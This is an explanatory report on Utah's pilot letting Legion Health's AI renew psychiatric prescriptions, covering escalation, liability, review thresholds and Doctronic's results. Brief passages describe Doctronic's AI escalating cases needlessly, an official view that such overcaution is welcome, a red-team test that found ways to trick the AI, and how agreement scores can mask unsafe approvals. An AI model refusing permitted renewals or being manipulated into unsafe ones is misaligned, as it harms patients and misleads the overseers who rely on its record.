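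Legion's monthly reports to OAIP must count both accepted and denied renewals. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the AI can deny a request by itself. It might, for example, reject a request for Xanax without sending the case to anyone, but leave every refusal on medical grounds to a clinician.

### How long does a clinician have?

*Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, says that patients who don't pass the checks will be "quickly connected to a clinician" and that there is an immediate review when the AI finds a serious risk. According to TechRepublic, the agreement sets a much looser time limit, under which urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours.

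The phrase could mean at least two things. If it means one business day, a request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday should be in the queue by 5 p.m. on Monday. If it means 24 working hours, at eight hours a day, the deadline is 5 p.m. on Wednesday. Either way, this deadline is for the request to join the queue. TechRepublic gives no deadline for a clinician to open it or contact the patient.

Software can put a case in a queue within seconds, so Legion may do far better than the limit. But the limit is the standard Utah can enforce, and a patient who has reported suicidal thoughts may need help the same evening. Legion hasn't published what the AI will tell that patient to do while waiting, such as calling a crisis line.

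OAIP's website also answers questions about a separate group of pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats conditions such as acne. There, OAIP promises round-the-clock access to a physician, but that promise may not cover Legion's patients.

### At the pharmacy

When a request passes, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy under the name of a licensed physician, who may not have looked at the case. OAIP says physicians approve some renewals directly and others through a protocol, a set of instructions they have written for the AI. The company must also tell the pharmacist when a renewal is AI-generated, according to Drug Topics.

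The pharmacist then makes the usual checks. They can see what else the pharmacy has dispensed to the patient, and may notice a drug interaction the patient didn't mention. If something looks wrong, they can use a direct line to a licensed professional at the company, which Utah requires in every prescription pilot. Legion can also give them the original prescriber's details on request.

Nobody has described a matching duty to tell the original prescriber about a renewal. Nau warned that a patient's usual doctor wouldn't know about a Doctronic renewal unless they looked for it, and the same could happen with Legion. A doctor who stops receiving renewal requests might reasonably conclude that the patient has stopped taking the drug. If the patient agreed, Legion could prevent this by sending the doctor a short notice of each renewal.

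### Two invented cases

Both of these patients are invented, and so are the exact questions and answers.

Dana is 41 and lives in Provo. She has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for two years, and her depression hasn't returned. She saw her family doctor two months ago. On Monday evening she notices that she has nine tablets and no refills left.

The patient subscribes, reads the notice about AI and opts in. She uploads her driver's license, a selfie and a photo of the bottle. The names on the license and bottle match, and the label shows sertraline at 100 mg. She reports no recent change to her treatment and no hospital stay. Her mood has been steady, she has no thoughts of harming herself, and she isn't pregnant. She has sometimes had a dry mouth since she started the drug, but it doesn't bother her.

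Nothing here calls for escalation, so the AI approves another supply at 100 mg. If Dana is among the first 250 patients, a clinician reviews her case before releasing the renewal. Otherwise it goes straight to the pharmacy. Suppose a dentist had prescribed her tramadol the week before and she hadn't thought to mention it. Tramadol is a painkiller that can react dangerously with sertraline. If she used the same pharmacy for both drugs, her pharmacist could spot the problem and call Legion before dispensing anything.

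Marcus is 29, lives in Ogden and has taken 10 mg of escitalopram for eight months. His ID and label pass the checks. He reports no side effects and no suicidal thoughts, and says the drug is working brilliantly. When asked about sleep, he writes that he has needed only three hours a night for the past week and has never had so much energy. He has also put $6,000 on a credit card to start two businesses.

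Marcus needs very little sleep without feeling tired, which is a common sign of mania, and his spending adds to the concern. His antidepressant may be the cause. The AI therefore has to stop and send the case to a clinician, even though his first few answers alone would make him an ideal candidate for a quick renewal. The clinician can ask about earlier episodes and any family history of bipolar disorder, speak to his usual prescriber, and decide whether he should keep taking the drug.

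If Marcus sends his request on Friday evening, the clinician may not see it until the following week. If he still has tablets, he'll need to know whether to take them in the meantime. Identifying the problem in his case also depends on the AI asking the right question. He would have passed a screening form that covered only whether his medication was working and whether he felt suicidal.

### What Legion has not made public

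Legion has not published the wording of its questions or said which answers lead to escalation. It also has not named the AI model that will read patients' answers. The model may not be one of the OpenAI or Anthropic models that the company's clinic software appears to use.

It is also unclear how much of the decision follows fixed rules. A fixed rule might send every patient who reports a hospital stay in the past year to a clinician, and an outside tester could confirm this in minutes. A rule about sleep could flag Marcus too, if the form asked how many hours he slept. But patients don't always describe their symptoms in terms that fit a form. A language model might recognize mania in a rambling message about two new businesses, but it could also miss it, or reach a different decision if the same patient worded the message differently.

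The safest design would probably use fixed rules to decide who is eligible and a language model that could add a reason to escalate but never overrule one. OAIP suggests a similar design when it says that companies build their tools so that the tools can't continue once a condition for escalation applies. This guarantees a stop only once the software recognizes the condition. A single yes-or-no answer may be enough to identify a hospital stay, but identifying mania may take some interpretation.

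MacWaters told Hart that the process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment". This suggests that the software compares several answers, or checks them against records. He cited the limits on drugs and patients, the AI's safety screens, the pharmacist's involvement and the option to escalate. He didn't say which answers Legion would verify independently.

If Legion uses an outside supplier's model, it will also have to decide what to do when the supplier replaces that model. A new version might be better overall but still handle some answers differently, including ones the old version escalated correctly. Legion could rerun a fixed set of test cases before each change, including patients like Marcus, but it hasn't said whether it plans to.

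## Which rules did Utah set aside, and who answers for a mistake?

Utah has agreed not to take licensing action against Legion for letting software authorize renewals, as long as the company keeps to its agreement. Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them, but courts haven't yet decided who would have to pay.

### The legal basis

OAIP's program for testing AI products, the AI Learning Laboratory, operates under chapter 13-72 of the Utah Code. A company applies by submitting a proposal and a safety plan.

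Drug Topics lists OAIP, DOPL, Legion Health, Inc. and Legion Health PA as the four parties to Legion's agreement. "PA" stands for professional association, a type of entity through which Texas physicians can practice. Texas and many other states restrict ordinary companies from practicing medicine, so online clinics often split into a professional entity that employs the clinicians and a corporation that supplies the software, office staff and money. Legion presumably works this way, and an injured patient's lawyer would probably sue both entities.

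The state's medical licensing board is not a party. Eleven of its 14 members later objected to the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### What DOPL has agreed not to enforce

According to OAIP's one-line summary of Legion's waiver, DOPL gives up specific enforcement actions for 12 months over the use of AI to authorize telehealth renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, shows in more detail what such a waiver involves. Legion's terms may differ in places, though the two agreements have the same purpose and came from the same office five months apart.

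Utah law forbids anyone to do the work of a licensed profession without a license. The central promise in Doctronic's agreement is that DOPL will take no action under that rule over the AI's renewals.

DOPL also relaxed the telehealth rules. Utah normally bars a provider from prescribing based only on an online questionnaire or a medical history supplied by the patient. Doctronic's AI counts as complying if it follows the steps in the company's own proposal. It also doesn't have to create medical records and make them available to the patient, as a telehealth provider ordinarily must. Doctronic promised to log every decision for reviewers, and federal privacy law may entitle patients to a copy. Still, an ordinary medical record would make it easier for a patient to prove what he had told the AI.

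The last part of the waiver protects the physicians whose names go on the prescriptions. DOPL won't discipline them for relying on the AI if they act only as the named prescriber and don't deal directly with the patient or another provider. This condition makes some sense, since a doctor who talks to a patient is practicing medicine in the usual way and should follow the usual rules. But it also gives doctors a reason to avoid talking to patients or other providers.

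These protections last only while the company keeps to the agreement. DOPL could act if Doctronic's AI renewed a drug that wasn't on the formulary, but probably not if the AI asked every required question about a permitted drug and then made a bad decision. Patients have most reason to worry about the second kind of mistake. OAIP could respond by demanding a plan to fix the problem or by ending the agreement.

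Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the Doctronic pilot a significant departure from the way states usually control medical practice, while JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* finds the agreement minimal on its face. Both descriptions are fair, because Utah changed very little text but allowed software to start doing a doctor's job. Most of the change was one agency's promise not to enforce existing rules.

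### What stays in force

The rest of the law still applies to Legion, including what OAIP calls "all standard patient protections and legal responsibilities". An injured patient keeps every legal remedy, according to the office's fact sheet on Legion.

Doctronic's agreement also bars the company from selling patients' data or using it for advertising, even after removing their names, and requires it to tell patients how to complain to OAIP. Doctronic needs OAIP's written approval to mention the agreement in promotional material. If Legion accepted the same condition, OAIP must have approved at least some of Legion's publicity.

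Utah refused to endorse either product, so if a patient sues, the company can't present the agreement as the state's finding that its AI is safe. OAIP could have been more consistent about this, though. Its page on the first pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, begins with the announcement that the office "has approved a new pilot program".

### How Legion's agreement compares with Doctronic's

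| | Legion | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Mid-March 2026 | October 2025 |
| Field | Psychiatry | General medicine, including some psychiatric drugs |
| Drugs | About 15 | 192 on the signed list |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and drugs that need new laboratory work or heart monitoring | Controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests |
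| Clinician review | First 250 requests before release, next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples | First 250 patients before release, next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Price | $19 a month | $4 per renewal |

The Doctronic price comes from Dinsmore. Dinsmore also describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which is stricter than the review in the signed agreement. It may be describing a later version, since OAIP's director can amend the company's proposal in writing.

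Legion's agreement is stricter about moving from one stage of review to the next because it sets minimum rates of agreement between the AI and clinicians. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to measure these rates but sets no minimum.

Doctronic's is more explicit about checking prescriptions. Its AI must look up each patient in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, and escalate the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. This check would catch an out-of-date label. Legion hasn't said whether it will do the same.

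Utah has kept using agreements of this kind. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's pilots also included Nolla and August AI.

### Was Legion first?

The two drug lists confirm that Legion wasn't the first company authorized to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications. Of the 13 drugs that TechRepublic names on Legion's formulary, 11, including all five SSRIs, were already on the list that Doctronic and Utah signed in October 2025, which lacked only trazodone and mirtazapine.

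Doctronic's list also included two older antidepressants, nortriptyline and doxepin, that TechRepublic doesn't mention in Legion's. Both are tricyclics, which are much more dangerous in overdose than SSRIs. So Doctronic, a general service, was allowed to renew some riskier psychiatric drugs than Legion, which specializes in psychiatry.

Legion's claim was about authorization, which Doctronic already had when Legion signed. A clinician was still approving every Doctronic renewal at that point, so Doctronic's AI hadn't yet prescribed anything by itself, but Legion's AI hadn't renewed anything either.

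"Prescribe" is also a generous word for a system that may only continue a drug and dose that someone else chose.

### Could the FDA step in?

Federal law generally allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the authority of a licensed practitioner. This is probably one reason AI renewals go out under a physician's name.

Federal law also has the FDA regulate medical devices, which can consist entirely of software. Roughly, software qualifies if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals, provided the professional can see the reasons for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. Legion might argue that its AI fits this exemption while a clinician checks the first 250 requests. That argument would be much weaker afterwards, when the AI's decisions would go to the pharmacy without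 a clinician seeing them first.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives, by contrast, regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the company is doing something the FDA regulates, and the executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission. If, as their argument implies, software counts as a device when it advises a doctor but as medical practice when it replaces one, a company could avoid federal review by removing the doctor.

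The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that the FDA had signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. That helps Legion but doesn't permanently exempt it. Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs, so Doctronic couldn't use the agreement as an excuse if the FDA later decided to intervene.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to judge the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea is to require some devices to show competence at their intended clinical task, much as clinicians must, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). For Legion, that could mean a federal test of whether its AI recognizes mania or a severe side effect.

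This would suit a renewal service better than a test of general medical knowledge. It would also bring the FDA close to licensing, which is traditionally the states' job. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts have questioned whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). A discussion paper creates no legal duties, so Legion doesn't have to pass such a test now.

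ABC News reported that Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho had introduced bills to license AI medical services. If a state did license an AI, its maker could argue that the software was a licensed practitioner under federal law, though the FDA or a court might not agree.

### Whom could a patient sue?

Suppose Marcus, the invented patient who was sleeping three hours a night, requests a renewal after Legion has finished its first 250 reviews, and the AI approves the request instead of escalating it. He keeps taking escitalopram, and two weeks later he is in the hospital with a severe manic episode and has $40,000 of debt.

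To win an ordinary negligence case, Marcus would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and caused his injury. Causation could be hard to prove because he had taken the drug for eight months and was showing signs of mania before he asked for the renewal. He would need to persuade a court that a clinician who read his answers would have acted in time to prevent at least some of the harm.

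**Legion** is the obvious defendant. Its agreement requires escalation when a patient shows signs of mania, so the AI's failure to escalate would help Marcus's case. But the court would have to choose a standard for judging the company. In a malpractice case, courts usually ask what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and most clinicians would have stopped at three hours of sleep. A court might instead ask whether Legion took reasonable care in designing and testing its software. Legion could then win by showing that it had passed all of Utah's checks, even if the AI made a mistake that few psychiatrists would make.

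Marcus could also argue that the AI was a defective product. Courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, so product liability law didn't apply, though some have recently been more open to such claims against apps. Damages could be disputed too, because Utah caps payments for pain and suffering in malpractice cases against healthcare providers, and it isn't clear that a software company counts as one.

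**The physician named on the prescription** may never have heard of Marcus. If the AI had made its mistake during the first 250 requests, a clinician would have reviewed his answers, and Marcus could have brought a fairly conventional malpractice claim against that clinician. After those requests, the doctor's lawyer would argue that there was no doctor–patient relationship, and Marcus's lawyer would answer that a doctor who lends their name to a prescription takes responsibility for it. If Legion's waiver resembles Doctronic's, it would protect the doctor from discipline by DOPL but not from this lawsuit.

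In comments to the FDA, doctors' organizations asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Even if the FDA agreed, state courts could still find a doctor negligent.

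**The pharmacy** is the least likely to lose a lawsuit. Its records would show a steady supply of escitalopram and nothing about the patient's sleep or spending. It would be more likely to be held liable if, as in Dana's case, it had dispensed two drugs that interact. Courts in many states, including Utah, don't generally expect pharmacists to question a valid prescription, since a doctor has already weighed the risks for that patient. That reasoning is weaker when the company has told the pharmacist that an AI made the decision. Doctronic's agreement doesn't suspend the rules on pharmacists' professional conduct, either.

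If Legion uses an outside company's language model, Marcus might also sue that company, which would probably argue that Legion chose how to use the model. Doctronic's agreement protects OAIP and DOPL by requiring Doctronic to cover any claims against them that arise from its work. The agreement also requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, but it sets no minimum level of malpractice insurance. A badly injured patient's compensation could depend as much on a young company's insurance as on the law.

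Courts have had little chance to answer these questions. About three months after Doctronic's service began operating, a clinician was still authorizing every renewal, and OAIP said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Even if a patient is injured, a lawsuit can take years, and many end in private settlements that set no precedent. A ruling in one state wouldn't bind courts in another. According to JD Supra, the legal duties for AI will likely be disputed mainly in state courts.

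### The small print

Utah says that its agreement with Legion Health waives no liability. That statement doesn't cover the company's terms of service, a separate contract that patients accept and in which a company can try to limit its liability.

OAIP found that Doctronic had done this. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the office objected to a clause in the company's terms saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same part of the terms, Doctronic denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, rejected liability for harm from delayed care or from misunderstanding what the AI said, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200 for practically everyone.

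The terms are hard to reconcile with what Doctronic had reportedly said. Two weeks before the memorandum, David Nau, the pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that the company had acknowledged that it and its physicians were liable for problems the AI caused.

OAIP argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause without replacing it. It also wanted Doctronic to stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals and to lift the damages cap for claims about those renewals. American courts often refuse to enforce malpractice waivers, but a patient who reads one may still conclude that calling a lawyer is pointless.

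The memorandum covers only Doctronic, and it isn't clear whether Legion's terms for the Utah service will include similar clauses. If Legion copied Doctronic's cap, the limit would again be $200, because six months of its $19 monthly subscription comes to $114. Before subscribing, a patient should look for any cap on damages, any denial of a doctor–patient relationship, and any clause that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

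## What must the AI show before clinicians stop checking every renewal?

Legion's AI has to match a clinician's decision on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Utah and Legion call the share of matching decisions concordance. Once the AI meets both thresholds, clinicians will check only a random sample each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's fact sheet on the agreement gives both thresholds, and Pennic gives the size of the monthly samples.

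| Phase | Requests | When a clinician reviews them | Concordance needed to move on | Most disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% | 4 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | More than 99% | 9 |
| 3 | All later requests | Afterwards, for a random 5–10% each month | No further phase | No published limit |

Five disagreements in the first 250 requests would be one too many, because that is exactly 98%.

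In phase 1, a clinician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, but in phase 2 the patient may already have collected the tablets when the clinician finds the mistake, so someone has to call them. Doctronic's clinicians are supposed to do this second kind of review soon after the AI issues the prescription, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Legion hasn't published a deadline for its phase 2 reviews.

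Phase 3 gives much weaker protection. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals in a month and five of them are wrong. A 5% sample has a 77% chance of missing all five, and even a 10% sample has a 59% chance. TechRepublic reported that the agreement also provides for audits after incidents, but those depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem.

Sources differ on who will review the renewals. OAIP's fact sheet calls for a licensed physician in phase 1, while TechRepublic's account of the agreement calls for a Utah-licensed clinician, which could mean a nurse practitioner. The reviewers will presumably work for Legion, as Doctronic's reviewers work for Doctronic.

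### What Legion has to report

Each month Legion must tell OAIP how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often it agreed with clinicians, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes. None of these reports is public, and there may be nothing to publish until the service opens. But OAIP's page on Legion has no section for report summaries, though its page on Doctronic does.

The contents of the reports can also change. According to OAIP's page on the Doctronic pilot, the office and the company agreed to focus on basic safety measures first and leave economic and public health outcomes until later. That order makes sense, but a pilot could pass its early checks before anyone knows whether it helps patients get their medication. About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, OAIP said it had no robust evidence of benefits.

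Adverse outcomes will be the hardest item to report accurately. If a patient is hospitalized with mania three weeks after a renewal, the hospital has no obvious reason to tell Legion. The company might learn of it only if the patient complained or answered a question about it at the next renewal. Legion could call a sample of patients a month after a renewal to ask how they were, but neither it nor OAIP has described any such follow-up.

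### How much can 250 cases prove?

Legion has to keep the rate at which clinicians disagree with the AI below 2%. If they disagree on four of the first 250 requests, or 1.6%, Legion passes. But another 250 requests would probably produce a slightly different rate, so statisticians report a confidence interval, a range of true rates that would fit the result reasonably well. For four in 250, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 4%, so the AI's long-run disagreement rate could be twice the limit.

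Some systems would also pass or fail by luck. An AI that agreed with clinicians 97% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing phase 1, and one that agreed 99% of the time would have about an 11% chance of failing. OAIP hasn't explained what happens after a failure. If Legion could try again with the next 250 requests, the 97% system would have about a one-in-three chance of passing within three attempts.

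Phase 2 gives a more precise answer. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would put the long-run rate between about 0.4% and 1.7%.

Serious harm should be much rarer than disagreement, so measuring it takes far more cases. If none of the 1,250 requests leads to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. (When there have been no events, three divided by the number of cases closely approximates the highest rate consistent with the data, which here is 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%.) At that rate, 20,000 renewals would lead to about 50 cases of serious harm. If Legion heard about only half of the harms, zero reported harms in 1,250 requests would be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 200.

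The thresholds count requests, and one patient may make several. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Someone who takes both sertraline and trazodone might likewise count twice at Legion, though the second request would add little evidence about how the AI handles different patients.

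Even a correct count of harms would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Some people with depression get worse under excellent psychiatric care, so one hospital admission among Legion's patients wouldn't prove that the AI was unsafe. OAIP acknowledged in its May memorandum on Doctronic that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in ways nobody has measured. If Legion's first users are young, healthy and comfortable with technology, its results may not apply to later patients.

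### What a high score can hide

Most people who ask to stay on an antidepressant that suits them probably should stay on it, so high concordance is easy to reach. If clinicians would approve 247 of 250 requests, a program that approved all 250 would reach 98.8% concordance and pass phase 1, even though it missed all three patients whose requests clinicians would not have approved.

Compare that program with a more careful one that escalates the same three patients but also sends six others to a clinician unnecessarily. (Both are invented.)

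| | Approves everything | Escalates cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it should have stopped | 3 | 3 |
| How many of them it stopped | 0 | 3 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 6 |
| Concordance | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The careful program fails even though it is clearly safer. The higher threshold in phase 2 would help, because a program that approved everything would make about 12 mistakes in 1,000 requests if clinicians refused the same share. But that program would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of making nine or fewer, which is few enough to pass. If clinicians refused fewer than 1% of requests, it would probably pass both phases.

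Legion's AI is supposed to escalate on a long list of warning signs, so it won't approve everything. But the example shows why OAIP needs to see both the share of unsafe requests that the AI approved and the share of safe requests that it escalated. A wrong approval can put a patient in the hospital, while a needless escalation takes some clinician time and may leave the patient without tablets for a few days.

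The public descriptions don't cover how Legion will count escalations. OAIP views escalation favorably, so a cautious escalation may not count as a disagreement. The careful program would then score 100%, but so would a program that sent nearly every patient to a clinician and was therefore useless as a renewal service.

Phase 1 may also include too few unsafe requests to measure how well the AI catches them. With only three, a system that caught half of unsafe requests would have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. Legion could measure this better before launch by writing 300 test cases that a clinician ought to stop, including some like Marcus's. If the AI caught all 300, its true miss rate on similar cases would probably be below 1%. Real patients would still sometimes have problems that the test cases didn't cover.

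### Do reviewers tend to agree with the AI?

People who check a computer's work often accept its answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Researchers have found that even experienced radiologists were more likely to misread a scan when software had suggested the wrong result. A clinician at Legion who has approved 80 sensible renewals in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

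The simplest protection is to have the clinician decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Legion could do this for all 250 requests in phase 1, since a clinician has to review each one anyway. It could also add invented cases with a serious problem to measure how often reviewers notice it. Legion hasn't said whether its reviewers will see the AI's answer first.

Even if the AI's recommendation is hidden, reviewers may still depend on information that the AI collected. If it never asks Marcus how he is sleeping, the clinician reads reassuring answers and wrongly approves the renewal, just as the AI did. Someone would have to speak to the patient separately or check an outside medical record to discover the mistake.

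Utah may soon define "meaningful review" of clinical AI in law. On 24 November, OAIP and state representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for a bill, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Legion's phase 1 could meet that definition, but phases 2 and 3 couldn't, because renewals go out before any review. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session, and OAIP says it is still open to changes.

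### What Doctronic's pilot has found

Doctronic's pilot offers the closest available evidence, and Utah published its first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
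| Escalate (280 requests) | 193 | 87, where the physician found the AI overly cautious |

Physicians thus agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and 69% of the escalations. Overall agreement was about 85%, far below Legion's thresholds. Even if only the recommendations to renew counted, a 91% agreement rate would produce 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 requests, and Legion is allowed at most four.

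Utah also published a figure more favorable to the AI. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, so the second physician must have found renewal appropriate in about two-thirds of the cases where the first wanted more information.

But the second physician looked only at the disputes. If that physician had also reread the renewals that the first one approved, they would probably have raised some new objections. The published method can't count such objections, so it can only raise the score. Legion could gain a lot from the same method. With twelve disagreements in 250 requests, it would score 95.2% and clearly fail, but if second reviewers sided with the AI in eight of them, the score would rise to 98.4% and Legion would pass.

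Some disagreement is to be expected. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a respectable result for the AI, but it makes Legion's 98% look odd. If two careful clinicians would disagree on 5% of requests, for example, Legion could reach 98% only if its reviewers agreed with the AI more often than with each other.

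Legion's task may be easier than Doctronic's, though, because its list excludes drugs that need new laboratory work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that Doctronic's physicians sometimes wanted confirmatory laboratory results before approving a renewal. But a patient's account of their mood is harder to interpret than a laboratory value, which may make Legion's task harder in that respect.

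The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it included 200 requests, for example, the 91% would have a confidence interval of roughly 85% to 95%. The figures also depend on the judgment of Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare reported the results while Doctronic was still in phase 1, so they can't show how the AI performs when nobody checks its decisions in advance.

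Doctronic also used a published scale to rate the risk in cases where the AI and a physician disagreed. In the cases that OAIP described after about three months, no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Rating the risk is useful because a missed manic episode and a minor disagreement about dry mouth lower concordance equally. Legion should rate its disagreements too, preferably with someone outside the company assigning the ratings.

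### Caution and tuning

The physicians judged nearly a third of Doctronic's escalations unnecessary. OAIP wrote in the data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It said that reducing overcaution could eventually improve access, but that it was in no hurry to do so.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Tuning could remove some needless escalations, but it could also let through patients whom the earlier version would have stopped. Agreement rates from before the change wouldn't show whether this had happened. If Legion tunes its AI after phase 1, OAIP could reasonably ask for another round of advance review.

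In a separate red-teaming test of Doctronic, outside testers acted as attackers and tried to trick the AI. They found potential vulnerabilities, but OAIP concluded that the pilot's protections substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. The distinction between attackers and typical users may be less reassuring in psychiatry, because an ordinary patient who fears losing access to an antidepressant also has a reason to mislead the AI by playing down side effects or suicidal thoughts.

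### The drug that Utah removed

According to the state's slides, one drug came off Doctronic's list. It was almost certainly flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms that can itself cause dangerous ones. In the May memorandum, OAIP had recommended removing it, and Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs, one fewer than the 192 on the signed list.

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised the concern publicly. OAIP consulted clinical experts and also proposed extra checks for several drugs that would stay on the list. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for instance, the AI should ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient answers yes to any screening question. Patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days.

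Clinicians read the list and recognized that a rare mistake with flecainide could kill someone. Agreement rates played no evident part in this. The AI and clinicians might have agreed on every flecainide renewal for five months without revealing the danger. Legion's shorter list avoids many such drugs, but it would be worth reviewing citalopram, for example, in the same way, because its risks depend on the patient's age and dose.

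### Will anyone outside Legion check the results?

The March 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* analysis of Doctronic's pilot credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found little evidence of how well the system had performed before launch. It also said there were no plans to commission an independent evaluation or publish the company's own findings. But in its May memorandum, OAIP said that findings would be made public, citing its January announcement of the pilot.

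Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, also warned about "scope creep" in the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, according to TechTarget. Once people accept an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received. The warning applies to Oskowitz's tuning, and it would apply to Legion if the company replaced its model after passing phase 2.

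Utah has since answered part of the criticism. It published the five-month results, began an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and arranged for a third party to validate the data the company reports. Mello is now listed as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group. OAIP has offered to let the medical licensing board review Doctronic's concordance and escalation figures. These are improvements, but the figures published in May still came from Doctronic's own reviewers.

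On 5 October 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced that the state was adding new pilots and working with third-party evaluators as part of its oversight of clinical AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) described tests of prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) reported contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. The names alone don't show which organizations will test tools in their own clinics and which will audit another company's results.

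It isn't clear whether any of the evaluators will examine Legion. The state's summary of the announcement refers to clinical AI pilots in general, which could include Legion's, but doesn't name the company. OAIP's page on Legion mentions monthly reports to the office but no outside evaluator. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Contact Us*, a page about applications, says the state may share proposals with independent clinical reviewers and evaluators. Their review could improve a plan before Utah signs an agreement, but the page doesn't provide for anyone to check a company's results afterwards.

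Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, argues that the main obstacle for medical AI as a whole is a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Legion's first 250 requests would be a good source of evidence. An outside psychiatrist could read all of them without seeing the AI's decisions or the first reviewer's, call some of the patients, and publish how many unsafe renewals the AI and the reviewer had each approved. This might take one person a couple of weeks.

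## Has the refill service started?

The service has apparently not started. On 2 December 2026, Constantin reported that Legion planned to launch the Utah pilot by the end of the year. Two days later, Pennic described the service in the present tense, as though patients were already using it, but gave no launch date or number of Utah patients. An article about the company would probably have mentioned a launch in those two days, so the plan reported on 2 December is still the best guide.

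Legion originally aimed to launch in April. A launch at the end of December would be about eight months late, and the company might then have less than eleven weeks left on its agreement with Utah.

### What people said in the spring

In early April, Hart reported that the program would start sometime that month and that Legion was only running a waitlist. His article's headline said chatbots were "now prescribing psychiatric drugs".

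The founders' launch post on Y Combinator's site is also ambiguous about whether the service has started. Under the heading "What we launched", they write that Legion "is rolling out" renewals in Utah, and they label this stage of their plan "today", but the post directs readers to the waitlist.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "launch". Y Combinator uses it for posts that present a company's product, and Legion's founders also refer to their "social media and press launch". In that sense Legion launched in March, but it hadn't opened the service to patients.

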